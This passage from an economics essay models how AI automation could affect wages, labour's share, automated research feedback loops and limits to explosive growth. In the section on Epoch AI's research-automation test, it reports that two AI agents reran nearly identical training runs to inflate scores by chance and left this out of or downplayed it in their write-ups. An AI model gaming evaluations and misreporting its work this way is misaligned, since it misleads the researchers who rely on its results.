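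During the transition, the effect on wages depends on whether compute or AI's abilities limit automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate a task only when it becomes worth the compute, and wages change smoothly. If AI's abilities are the limit, firms automate a task as soon as AI can do it, and workers' pay drops abruptly when their last task is automated. An hour of programming costs $1 to $10 when done by AI and $50 to $100 when done by a person, which suggests that changes will be abrupt, at least in office work.

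In *Discussion*, a reply written for the same conference volume, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt several of the assumptions. They argue that compute cannot replace athletes, because spectators pay to see humans struggle. This does little harm to the growth result, since they show that not every task has to be automated, only enough for output to expand without limit. Their objection to assuming constant returns in labour and compute alone is more serious, because scarce materials could still hold growth back. Satiation could also hold it back if people stop wanting more of what machines make.

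They also object that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. In their data, the yearly gain in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. If hardware and algorithms both stalled, more compute would cost proportionally more, and the economy's stock of compute could level off. This is the case in which sA does not exceed δ. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for AI chips shows that the slowdown in ordinary processors has not reached the chips that matter here, although that series covers only three years.

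Thompson and colleagues also cite an analysis of computer vision in which human workers stay cheaper for decades at many tasks that machines can already do, even if the cost of automating them halves every year. The benchmark prices have fallen much faster than that, but a shop that wants a camera to check its shelves also has to pay for installation and upkeep, and those costs do not fall with the price of tokens.

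### Rising pay, vanishing share

Labour's share of income can shrink while wages rise, if other income grows faster. In the earlier CES economy with σ = 2, a hundredfold rise in capital cuts labour's share to 17% but raises output 16-fold, so wages quadruple. If capital multiplies ten-thousandfold, the share is 2% and wages are 34 times higher. Wages rise because the few things that people do differently from machines become more valuable as machines become plentiful. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation and the Long Run Share of Labor*, reach a similar result without any technical progress. In their model, people can multiply their claims on capital indefinitely but cannot clone their own skills, so labour's share gradually tends to zero while real wages may rise forever.

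When machines are perfect substitutes for people, more machines do not raise wages. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants with the same skills as the natives, whose arrival leaves wages unchanged once the stock of equipment has grown to match. Wages then depend on technology, which can lower them. In their robot model, if equipment has an exponent of one third in the production function, wages fall when robots improve more than three times as fast as general productivity. In Hanson's model, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

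Erdil and Besiroglu's figures show how far wages could fall. If AI workers cost $15,000 each, the economy grows at 28% and capital earns about 150% a year before depreciation. A firm will then pay a person only about $23,000 a year, which is what a $15,000 machine has to earn. That is less than a third of the wage the same formula gives for an average American worker today. Pay falls because the equipment that people used to work with now earns more alongside machines.

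Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages cannot fall below their level before AI if labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so nobody would work outside it for less. If the zone also needed tractors and offices, it would have to rent them at the new rate of return. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument then fails for wages alone, but adds that the combined income from labour and those other inputs would still rise. People who live only on wages might therefore lack the protection that people who own their tools would have. Thompson and colleagues add that today's workers would be comparing full automation with partial automation, which may already pay them more than they would earn with no automation.

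Labour's share can also hold steady while capital grows explosively. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines alone build machines, but consumer goods still need people, in Cobb-Douglas form. With C for consumption and s now the fraction of machines assigned to building others:

dK/dt = sAK − δK

C = ((1 − s)K)^α × L^(1−α)

With α at a third and capital growing by 30% a year, consumption grows by 10%. Workers receive two thirds of consumer spending indefinitely, or about 61% of all income when s is 22%. Machines become cheaper relative to consumer goods by about a fifth every year, so they count for little in total spending, and a statistical office would record growth of about 12%. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on σ being exactly 1 in consumer goods. If σ is above 1, labour's share falls, and if it is below 1, consumption growth slows to the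 rate at which people themselves become more productive.

Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, looks harder at the possibility that people will simply want things made by people, such as concerts. Suppose someone's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In this example, machine-made goods can give up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most one. With labour (L) fixed at 1, labour gets 9% of spending when capital (K) is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Labour's share rises because people run out of uses for more machine-made goods long before they run out of uses for more human-made ones, such as concerts.

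Trammell still expects labour's share to approach zero. Other things, such as natural resources and fast transport routes, will also stay scarce. Demand for lawyers, marketing or weapons may never be satiated, because buyers want more than their rivals have. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy, and people give up more by spending an evening at a mediocre play when the alternative is superb and nearly free. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of GDP, and wages in that sector less than 0.6%, so human performance would have to grow a great deal to sustain labour's share by itself.

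Anyone who expects human-made goods to keep labour's share high should also lower their growth forecast, since GDP would then consist mostly of goods whose output cannot be scaled up. This limit may still leave room for a lot of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if people insisted on human work for a quarter of what they buy, and σ between goods were only a third, output could still rise eightfold, which is 23% a year if spread over a decade.

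## Adding automated research

In an economy run by machines, growth is sA − δ, so it rises with A. Most improvements in A come from research, which people still do, and the number of people barely grows. If machines could do research, an economy could buy more of it. Higher output would fund more machine researchers, whose discoveries would raise A and increase output further.

This loop can run while people remain essential in factories and hospitals, so it could speed up growth long before machines can do all the work. But ideas get harder to find, so the loop accelerates only if research funding grows fast enough to compensate.

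### When the loop speeds up

Papers on this subject define A in two ways. In some it multiplies labour only, and in others it is total factor productivity, which multiplies all of output. The same history gives a different value of r under each definition. In the formulas that follow, A is total factor productivity.

With a constant population, and leaving out constants, output is

Y = A × K^α

where α is the exponent on everything that investment can multiply, including any artificial labour in production. It is about a third today. Research follows the semi-endogenous law, with machines in place of people:

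growth rate of A = K^λ × A^(−β)

As in Solow's model, capital ends up growing in proportion to output. Putting Y in place of K in the first formula gives Y = A^(1/(1−α)), and capital rises with A in the same way. The second formula then becomes

growth rate of A = A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

When that exponent is positive, every improvement speeds up the next and growth is hyperbolic. Since r is λ/β, the condition is

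r > 1 − α

Trammell and Korinek derive the same condition. At r = 0.32, the usual estimate for the whole economy, a 1% rise in productivity makes ideas so much harder to find that keeping up the pace takes 1/0.32, or about 3.1%, more research. With α at a third, the same 1% raises the stock of machines by only 1.5%, so research falls behind and growth fades. The loop would speed up only if α passed 0.68, about twice its present value. If machines could do all the work in production, α would be 1 and any r above zero would be enough. Even if natural resources kept 5% of income, r would only have to exceed 0.05.

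### Machine researchers, human workers

Suppose AI could do all the research while production went on needing people as much as it does now. With n for population growth, the long-run growth of income per person is

with human researchers: r × n / (1 − α)

with machine researchers: r × n / (1 − α − r)

Trammell and Korinek let A multiply labour in this calculation, which amounts to setting α to zero in these two formulas. At r = 1/3, automating research then raises growth from a third of the rate of population growth to half of it. If r = 1/3 instead refers to total factor productivity, with α at a third, growth rises from half the rate of population growth to the full rate, because each improvement also leads to more capital. With population growing by 1% a year, growth would rise from 0.5% to 1%. In either case, automating research alone would leave long-run growth below the 2% a year of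 the past 150 years.

The long run could take decades to arrive, and the years before it might look very different. According to Trammell and Korinek, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of American output, so it could rise a lot.

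In an economy where productivity had been growing by 1% a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3, a permanent tenfold increase in research effort would immediately raise productivity growth to 10%. Growth would fade to 2.5% after ten years, by which time productivity would be 59% higher, compared with 10% higher without the extra research. In the long run, productivity would be a little more than double what it would otherwise have been. If researchers duplicated each other's work enough to lower λ to a half, growth would initially rise to only about 3%. Some of the machine researchers would presumably work on better robots, and if they succeeded, α would rise and the faster growth might never fade.

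### How fast ideas get harder to find

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains r as the number of times a field's technology doubles when the total research ever done in that field doubles. If r is 1, a field that supplies its own researchers grows at a constant rate. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

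| Field | r | What grew, and what researchers put in | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 0.32 | Total factor productivity against research effort | Average ability of researchers may have fallen |
| Whole US economy, corrected for ability | 0.6 | The same | Copies of one good researcher may think alike |
| AI software | Above 1 | Computing power saved at a given capability, against the number of AI researchers | Computing power for experiments grew too |
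| Chips | About 5 | Chip efficiency against semiconductor researchers | Other industries may have helped |

The first and last figures come from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues. The chip figure can be checked by comparing the 18-fold rise in research effort, about four doublings, with the roughly twenty doublings of chip density. In the economy as a whole, doubling productivity takes about three doublings of research.

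Part of the gap comes from what people count. Doubling a computer's transistors does not make its owner twice as rich, so a field can have a high r and contribute only modestly to total factor productivity. The physical count is the right one for the research loop, because twice the computing power runs twice as many AI researchers. Another part of the gap may not be real, because chipmakers have drawn on advances in optics, chemistry and software that their own researchers did not make. If those advances were counted as inputs, r would be lower than 5.

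The correction for ability comes from Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that researchers' average talent fell as a larger share of people went into research. AI firms could avoid this by running many copies of their best model. At r = 0.6, automated research alone would produce hyperbolic growth if α exceeded 0.4. The 42% capital share of American private business would pass that threshold, but the usual one third would not. Even just below the threshold, the long-run formula gives extreme growth rates. With r at 0.6, α at one third and population growing by 1% a year, income per person eventually grows by 9% a year. Nobody knows r or α for a future economy well enough to say whether it would cross the threshold.

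Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers behind it has grown. If so, AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips could improve their own software at an accelerating pace. Forethought suggests that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months.

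### Chips, software and the rest of the economy

Better chips run more AI researchers, who write better software, and a richer economy buys more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the research sectors as a network in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. In their model, growth explodes if the combined feedback through technology and spending is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Checking this condition requires knowing the labour share, the returns to research in each sector, and the fraction of each sector's human tasks that AI takes over.

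In a simplified version with round numbers, the effective number of AI workers is chip spending times chip quality times software quality. If AI takes over a fraction f of the tasks that people now do in every sector, a 1% rise in the number of AI workers raises research effort by f%. With the r values above, chips eventually improve by 5f% and software by about f% (taking r for software as 1). Output rises by about 1.5f%, partly from the extra work and partly from higher productivity. Together, these changes produce 7.5f% more AI workers. Once f passes 1/7.5, or about 13%, the original 1% increase leads to a further increase of more than 1%, and growth explodes.

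The full model's threshold is also 13%, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' own summary for general readers. Doubling long-run growth would require automating 8% of tasks, compared with about 7% in the simple model. In the full model, a task in chip research counts about ten times as much as a task in making final goods, compared with five times as much in the simple one.

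The 13% figure is a share of the tasks that people do today, so it can't be compared with Jones and Tonetti's estimate that machines already do 81% of all tasks. The 13% figure also depends heavily on the returns to chip research. If these were the same as the returns to research in general, the simple version's threshold would be 36%.

In the working paper's headline simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and output becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years. In the simple version, software contributes 1 to the loop and everything else adds 0.32, so the total of 1.32 passes the test. If r for software were 0.6 instead of 1, the total would be 0.92 and growth would not explode. So even in this favourable case, the result depends on how much of past software progress came from researchers.

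Passing the threshold is also a poor guide to timing. Davidson and colleagues note that output near it may take many decades to diverge. They also assume that tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, so the tasks left to people never become a bottleneck. If σ between tasks were instead 0.5 and AI started with 13% of the income from them, a tenfold rise in the number of AI workers would cut AI's share to 1.5%, and each further 1% increase in AI workers would generate only about another 0.1%. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter, and show that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. The condition for explosive growth then depends on the speed of automation, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, and 13% is no longer the threshold. Anton Korinek, one of the four economists, has since gone on leave to run research on the economics of transformative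 AI at the Anthropic Institute.

### Experiments need more than thought

A chemist who thinks twice as fast still waits just as long for a reaction to finish. Computing power limits AI research in a similar way, since a laboratory with a million machine researchers has to divide its chips among their experiments. If thinking accounts for half the cost of research and becomes free and unlimited, the weak-links formula implies that total research effort rises by a factor of 1.3 if σ between thinking and experiments is 0.3, 2 if σ is 0.5, and 8 if σ is 0.75. With a fixed stock of chips, any σ below 1 eventually stops the software loop from accelerating.

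This affects the estimates of r as well. Studies that find r above 1 for software measure effort by the number of researchers, but the laboratories were buying chips much faster than they were hiring. According to figures cited by Davidson and colleagues, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing power needed for a given performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. At those rates, computing power doubles 1.7 times a year and software quality 1.6 times. If experiments were the only input that mattered, r would be about 0.9. Trammell and Korinek report slower software progress, with requirements halving each year, which would make r about 0.6. These estimates are rough, because much of the computing power serves customers instead of research and the two growth rates cover different periods. But a software explosion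 on fixed chips requires r above 1, and the case for one looks much weaker once computing power counts as an input.

Better software reduces the compute a given experiment needs. This helps less if researchers can learn only from experiments on models as large as the newest ones, because those experiments keep needing more compute. I don't think outsiders can tell whether researchers are limited in this way, because the evidence is in the laboratories' records of which small experiments carried over to large models.

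Data raises a similar problem. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI may have advanced so quickly because researchers found ways to use the huge amount of text on the internet, and that further progress may need a record of what people learn as they do their jobs. Even a million AI researchers as capable as Einstein would then have to wait for the economy to generate this data. The scarce input to research would grow with output, so the feedback loop would have to pass through the rest of the economy, where the test is r > 1 − α.

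### Too many researchers at once

Even with unlimited chips and data, a thousand times as many researchers need not make progress a thousand times faster, or even ten times. Growth models allow for some waste by setting λ below 1, but they still assume that enough researchers could produce any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because improvements have to go through several rounds of design, building and testing. This limits how much research anyone can usefully do at one time. Better tools for dividing up the work, such as an accurate simulator of the production line or software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise the limit.

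Say the ceiling rises with technology as A^π. When research is at the ceiling, the growth rate of A is A^(λπ − β), so growth in A explodes only if r × π is above 1. Trammell describes three outcomes. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual test holds. If it rises more slowly than that but still fast enough, the explosion comes later. If it only just offsets the growing difficulty of ideas, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate. (In an economy where machines also do all the production, steady growth in A would still be enough to make output accelerate.)

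A new copy of a machine researcher can start with everything its colleagues know, without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies also share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. This is a reason to doubt the r of 0.6, which depends on running many copies of the best researcher. AI teams are currently less varied than human ones, though they may become more varied if developers learn to train them differently.

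Nobody has measured π. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more cheaply, and the same fixed time to work on it. This would show at what size extra agents mostly repeat each other, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that size changes. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion, but argues that past growth rates alone aren't enough to predict when.

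### When new inventions ruin old ones

Firms pay for research because a successful invention earns profits until somebody invents something better. If inventions arrive faster, each one earns for a shorter time. In growth models built on this idea, which economists trace to Joseph Schumpeter, inventions cannot keep arriving ever faster, because the expected life of each monopoly would shrink to nothing and nobody would pay for the next invention. Trammell and Korinek point out that many of these models already treat capital as the only input to research and still predict no growth explosion. Aghion and colleagues even give an example in which automating part of research lowers growth. AI speeds up only one of two research stages, so inventions become obsolete sooner and firms invest less in the other stage.

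AI firms have not behaved this way so far. Google released four new versions of its Gemini models within a few months in 2026, and its parent, Alphabet, expected to spend around $205 billion that year on AI infrastructure and related projects, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). Some of that spending makes sense even if models go out of date quickly, because the data centres can run the next model too. A firm also loses less when it replaces its own product than when a rival does, and governments fund research without needing a profit. The argument is stronger for a drug company that needs ten years of sales to recover the cost of one trial.

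### How much research machines do today

In the growth models, machines can do research as well as people can. David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI tested how close AI is to this and reported the results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). They asked AI agents to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. They compared the results with SDPO, a technique from a recent research paper that the agents had not seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

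GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, reached 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after allowing for its method making training much slower. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their logs show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

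The technique was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they also failed to match it. Fable 5 failed too when Owen and Bye gave it the original paper. This suggests that AI still has difficulty both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. However, the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

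A smaller experiment had a similar outcome. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents spent six days on the main questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within a day because of poor data, and they left more than half of one budget unspent. The reviewers knew that machines had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Even so, giving up early is a failure of judgement that more computing power would not obviously fix.

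Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of it. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the report's figures. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code. The share of code changes that staff left entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. An internal index built on 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but over so few months the difference could easily be chance. Google DeepMind also based its judgement on acceleration partly on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

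The 11.9% covers only code changes, which are one part of software research, while the 13% threshold assumes the same degree of automation across the whole economy, including chip research, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If AI did 12% of software research and nothing elsewhere, the simple version of the network model would give a loop strength of about 0.12, well below the 1 needed for an explosion. At that strength, one would expect a small acceleration that is hard to tell from noise.

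Other firms report more automation, though not of the whole research loop. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rated all three models in the family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Yet the news site The Decoder reported that the largest model, Sol, had carried out the later stages of training for the smallest, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. The site also reported Anthropic's statement in June that no AI system could yet design its successor without human help, although people at Anthropic made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. In interviews for a report by the firm Gladstone AI, specialists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they expected full self-improvement within 3 to 12 months.

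Mathur reports that by the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, was crediting self-improvement with the recent leap in the company's models. The October report had attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power. Both could be right if the newer models changed things within weeks, but the October report backed its finding with measurements, while Kavukcuoglu made his claim in a newspaper interview. A firm could try to settle the matter by publishing its progress per unit of computing power, which should rise if AI researchers are driving the gains and stay flat if additional chips are.

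## What limits growth once labour does not

If machines did both the work and the research, the economy would still grow at sA − δ, where s is the share of output invested, A is the output of each machine, and δ is the rate at which machines lose value. Successful research would raise A, but a resource that nobody can make may hold it down. Rapid progress makes machines lose value sooner, which raises δ, and savers may not put up enough money, which lowers s. New machines also take time to arrive, and people may want things that machines cannot supply.

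### A resource that nobody can build

Let Z stand for land and everything else that nature supplies in a fixed quantity, and let a be the share of income earned by inputs that an economy can build. With A as total factor productivity, the Cobb-Douglas form is

Y = A × K^a × Z^(1−a)

The long-run growth rate then has the same form as in Zeira's model of automation, with g_A for the growth rate of productivity:

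long-run growth = g_A / (1 − a)

Today economies cannot build workers, so a, the share of income going to inputs they can build, is about a third, and productivity growth of 1% a year supports output growth of 1.5%. If machines could do all human work, only natural resources would remain outside a. Trammell and Korinek put the natural resource share of income below 5%, with no appreciable rise. With a at 95%, the same 1% of productivity growth supports output growth of 20% a year. A resource share of 10% would halve that growth rate, while sustaining 30% growth would need a share of about 3%. A fixed resource keeps growth from accelerating when productivity rises steadily, but it allows a very high constant rate.

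Growth takes a long time to reach that rate. If an economy saves 22% of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year and starts with today's ratio of output to capital, one third, it grows at about 3% a year at first and at 10% after a century. If machines instead start by producing 1.6 times their own value each year, growth begins at 30% and takes about forty years to slow to 25%. Over a forecaster's horizon, the cost of machines therefore matters far more than a 5% resource share.

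By the end of those forty years, however, output has grown by a factor of tens of thousands on the same land. Cobb-Douglas allows this because it lets machines replace resources without limit. If machines and resources are gross complements instead, output eventually becomes proportional to the quantity of resources times the efficiency with which the economy uses them. The formula used earlier for labour gives the ceiling, with 20 (one divided by a 5% share) in place of 1.5.

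| σ between resources and everything else | Highest output that more machines could bring (today = 1) | Output when resources take 32% of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6.4 |
| 0.7 | About 1,100 | 76 |

The last column marks roughly where the research loop would stop speeding up growth. At r = 0.32, the loop needs buildable inputs to earn at least 68% of income. Below that share, growth depends increasingly on resource-saving technology. Trammell and Korinek show that if r is below 1, such growth eventually slows even when machines do all production and research. With λ = 1 and β = 3, annual growth of 30% would fall to about 4% within ten years of resources becoming the only limit, and output would rise only 2.6-fold in that time.

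The answer again depends mainly on σ, the elasticity of substitution. In the studies that Trammell and Korinek cite, the elasticity between energy and other inputs is often far below 1 over short periods and considerably higher over long ones. Trammell and Korinek infer that resources have kept a low share of income only because people kept inventing ways to save them. An economy that doubled every year or two would have little time for such adjustments, so the short-run estimates may describe such rapid growth better than the long-run ones.

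### Energy, land and minerals

The ceilings in the table assume a fixed supply of resources, but people use only a small part of what the planet offers. According to Trammell and Korinek, the world uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in step with output at 30% a year, it would match that sunlight in about 32 years. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for only about a thousandfold increase, which would take 26 years, though their figure for current energy use looks about double the actual amount. They also count 1.5 million square kilometres of built-up land out of 100 million that are habitable, which leaves room for a 67-fold increase, or 16 years of growth at 30%.

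These energy limits leave plenty of room for growth to 2050 but little for growth to 2100. The practical limits are lower, since solar panels will not cover all land and ocean. Efficiency gains would delay the point at which growth reaches these limits, and energy has so far become steadily less important to the value of output in rich countries.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, argue that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year and so bring the exhaustion of the Earth's energy from millennia to decades away. They also state that the time to exhaustion is inversely proportional to the growth rate, but by that rule a fivefold rise in growth would only cut three thousand years to about six hundred. Starting from today's use, growth of 3% reaches the whole flow of sunlight reaching the Earth in about 290 years, and growth of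 15% does so in about 60. Their estimate of decades is therefore right for 15% growth, but at 3% the limit is centuries away rather than millennia.

Minerals look less worrying. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Mining accounts for about 1% of output, so even if extraction became ten times as costly, it would absorb only about a tenth of output. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but the climate limits how much of them anyone should burn. Binder estimates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every year.

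Natural resources limit how high output can go, probably to many times today's level. They could slow growth well before that point if the economy expanded faster than engineers could find substitutes.

### How long it takes to build

Binder also uses the tables to calculate how fast the industries that make machines, materials and energy could reproduce themselves and their robot workforce once robots can do every job. Binder finds that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

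That result depends heavily on the saving rate. If output doubles every 20 months with half of it reinvested and 5% of capital wearing out each year, then A, the annual output per unit of capital, is about 0.9. With the same A and today's saving rate of 22%, output would grow about 15% a year and double in a little under five years. Binder replies that countries and firms would reinvest most of their output for fear of falling behind, which is plausible for military rivals but less so for households.

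The transition would also take time. In Binder's simulation of a boom that starts today, overall production takes several years to double. Electricity output takes about four years to double and two more to double again, because power stations are already a large part of the capital stock. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, so physical goods would at first become more expensive, and factories might hire more people.

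The latest figures show that the parts are growing at different rates. The computing rows come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers* and *AI chips*, two collections of estimates updated in November 2026, and from its analysis of the largest sites. The robot figures come from Denain and Rivière and cover production up to 2025.

| What firms are building | Doubling time | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
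| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 9 months | |
| Largest data centre, by computing power | 7 months | Under 2 years from empty land |
| Largest data centre, by electrical power | 10 months | Under 2 years from empty land |
| Humanoid robots (16,000 in 2025) | 6 months | Factory: 6–9 months at best in China, 2 years or more in most Western countries |
| Robotic arms (570,000 in 2025) | About 8 years | Similar |
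| All electricity, in Binder's simulated boom | 4 years, then 2 | |

Chip sales, measured by computing power, have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Even the slower rate is far faster than a whole economy could grow, so chips are unlikely to be the input that limits growth for long. Electricity is a more likely limit. If data centres' demand for it kept doubling every ten months while supply took four years to double, they would soon have to take power from other users.

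The robot figures are easy to misread, because a few thousand extra machines can double the output of such a small industry. Denain and Rivière think most buyers of humanoids today want them for research or publicity. The tightest constraint they find is the supply of reducers, the gear units that turn a motor's speed into the force a joint needs. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them, and current world output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030.

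If production reached 10 million a year and then doubled annually, the world would not have a billion humanoids until around 2037, even if none broke down. That would be fewer than one for every three workers. Someone who expects capable robots in 2028 should therefore expect their full effect on output almost a decade later, unless the robots speed up their own manufacture, a possibility Denain and Rivière leave out.

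People directed by AI could fill some of the gap. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how quickly automated industry could expand, estimates that output could rise about tenfold before robots do the physical work. It multiplies a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling from moving people into manual jobs. These factors are rough judgements, and the tripling would require much better management. A tenfold rise over ten years would mean growth of 26% a year.

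Construction delays lower the growth rate even when machines are cheap. If a machine starts work τ years after somebody pays for it, then in steady growth

g = s × A × e^(−gτ) − δ

because the machines arriving now come from the smaller economy of τ years ago. With A at 1.6, saving at 22% and wear at 5%, growth is 30% without a delay. It is about 25% with the seven or eight months that a fast Chinese factory takes, and 19% with a Western delay of two years. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the effect of delays as minor, but near the 30% threshold a two-year delay removes a third of the growth. They also observe that China's fastest sustained growth was about 10% a year, with single years near 15%, so explosive growth would require twice the best pace on record. Building time slows growth and postpones its start, but it sets no ceiling on output.

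### Machines that go out of date

A chip can lose most of its value to obsolescence while it still works. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, an essay on whether capital will take all income, Albrecht (2026) reckons that AI hardware might lose 5% of its value a year to physical decay and another 20% to 30% to obsolescence. Faster AI progress speeds up obsolescence, so the same progress that makes machines good substitutes for people also makes them more expensive to own.

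In the growth rule, raising the depreciation rate δ from 5% to 20% halves growth from 30% to 15% when A = 1.6 and s = 0.22. Raising δ to 30% cuts growth to 5%. With A = 1, δ = 20% and the same s, growth is only 2%.

But this arithmetic overstates the damage. When a better chip comes out, last year's chip still does the same number of calculations. Its price falls because the new one does more for the same money, and that improvement belongs in A. A forecaster who raises δ for obsolescence but leaves A alone therefore counts the loss from progress without the gain. The full loss occurs only if firms scrap old machines that still work. They have a reason to do so when electricity is scarce, because the power used by old chips could run better ones, so obsolescence and the power shortage make each other worse.

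Owners bear the machines' loss of value, whatever happens to the calculations, so they will invest only if the return covers it. Albrecht puts the required return at 33% a year, made up of 30% for depreciation and 3% for waiting. Machines with an A (annual output per unit of capital) of 1.6 easily exceed this, but at today's ratio of output to capital, one third, they would only just break even. Albrecht adds that capital grows without bound only if returns stay above the required level forever, and that otherwise the economy settles at a finite level, perhaps with 70% or 80% of income going to capital.

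How far output could grow before accumulation stopped would depend mostly on resources. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between resources and machines were 0.5 and machines started with an A of 1.6, returns would fall to 33% once output had grown about 11-fold. If investment had to return only 8%, to cover wear and waiting, accumulation would continue until output had grown about 16-fold. Obsolescence, which accounts for the rest of the 33%, would therefore lower the ceiling by only about a third.

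Savers also respond to returns, which the fixed 22% ignores. In the standard theory of saving, which Trammell and Korinek use,

growth of consumption = (return after depreciation − impatience) / η

where η measures how much people dislike having their consumption change over time. At A = 1.6, with 5% wear and 3% impatience, an η of 5 gives growth of 30% and a saving rate of 22%. Raise depreciation to 20%, and growth falls only to 27%, because people now save 30% of output. Most economists would choose an η well below 5, which implies still more saving. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly calculate that with 30% depreciation, a saving rate of 40% would still produce explosive growth.

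The theory would fail if η rose quickly with wealth, so that rich people stopped caring about becoming richer. It would also mislead if most of the capital belonged to retired people who were spending it, as in some of the models Trammell and Korinek review. Real households may not respond to a return of 150% as the formula predicts, since they have never been offered one. Saving is therefore more likely to reduce the effect of obsolescence than to remove it.

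### Money for the next machine

Workers' savings help to pay for machines, and the machines then take over part of the workers' income. A fast transition could in this way use up some of its own funding. Edhan and Hellman work out when automation no longer needs that money, a condition they call breakaway:

saving from capital and artificial labour ≥ cost of maintaining the system + cost of automating further

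Suppose annual output is 100, of which ordinary capital earns 33, and maintaining and extending automation costs 22. If the owners of machines save 40% of their income, they need an income of 55 to cover that cost. Ordinary capital provides 33, so artificial labour has to earn the other 22, and breakaway comes while people still earn 45. If the owners save 30%, breakaway comes when people earn about 27, and if they save 22%, it comes when people earn nothing.

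Breakaway can therefore come long before full automation, or an economy can automate nearly everything and still depend on workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman also prove that an extra step of automation can make the process better able to finance itself while lowering output. When artificial labour is still scarce compared with people, giving it another task reduces production but moves income towards owners, whose savings pay for more machines. A self-financing boom therefore does not prove that the economy is growing faster.

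The model fixes how much people save from each kind of income, so the result depends on who receives the income that workers lose. Total saving falls only if the recipients save less of it than the workers did. Owners of capital already save a larger share of their income than wage earners, so automation would probably increase the supply of finance.

The firms building AI now would fail a similar test. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then need money from lenders, shareholders or their own reserves to expand further. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power, though that can change quickly if lenders lose confidence. A shortage of finance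 could interrupt the expansion for years, but it would not limit the output of an economy that had already passed breakaway.

### Work that people want people to do

Machines might produce everything else in abundance while people went on wanting human teachers, carers and musicians. If people insist on human work for a share f of what they buy, and machines make the rest nearly free, the most that output can rise is

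f^(−1/(1−σ))

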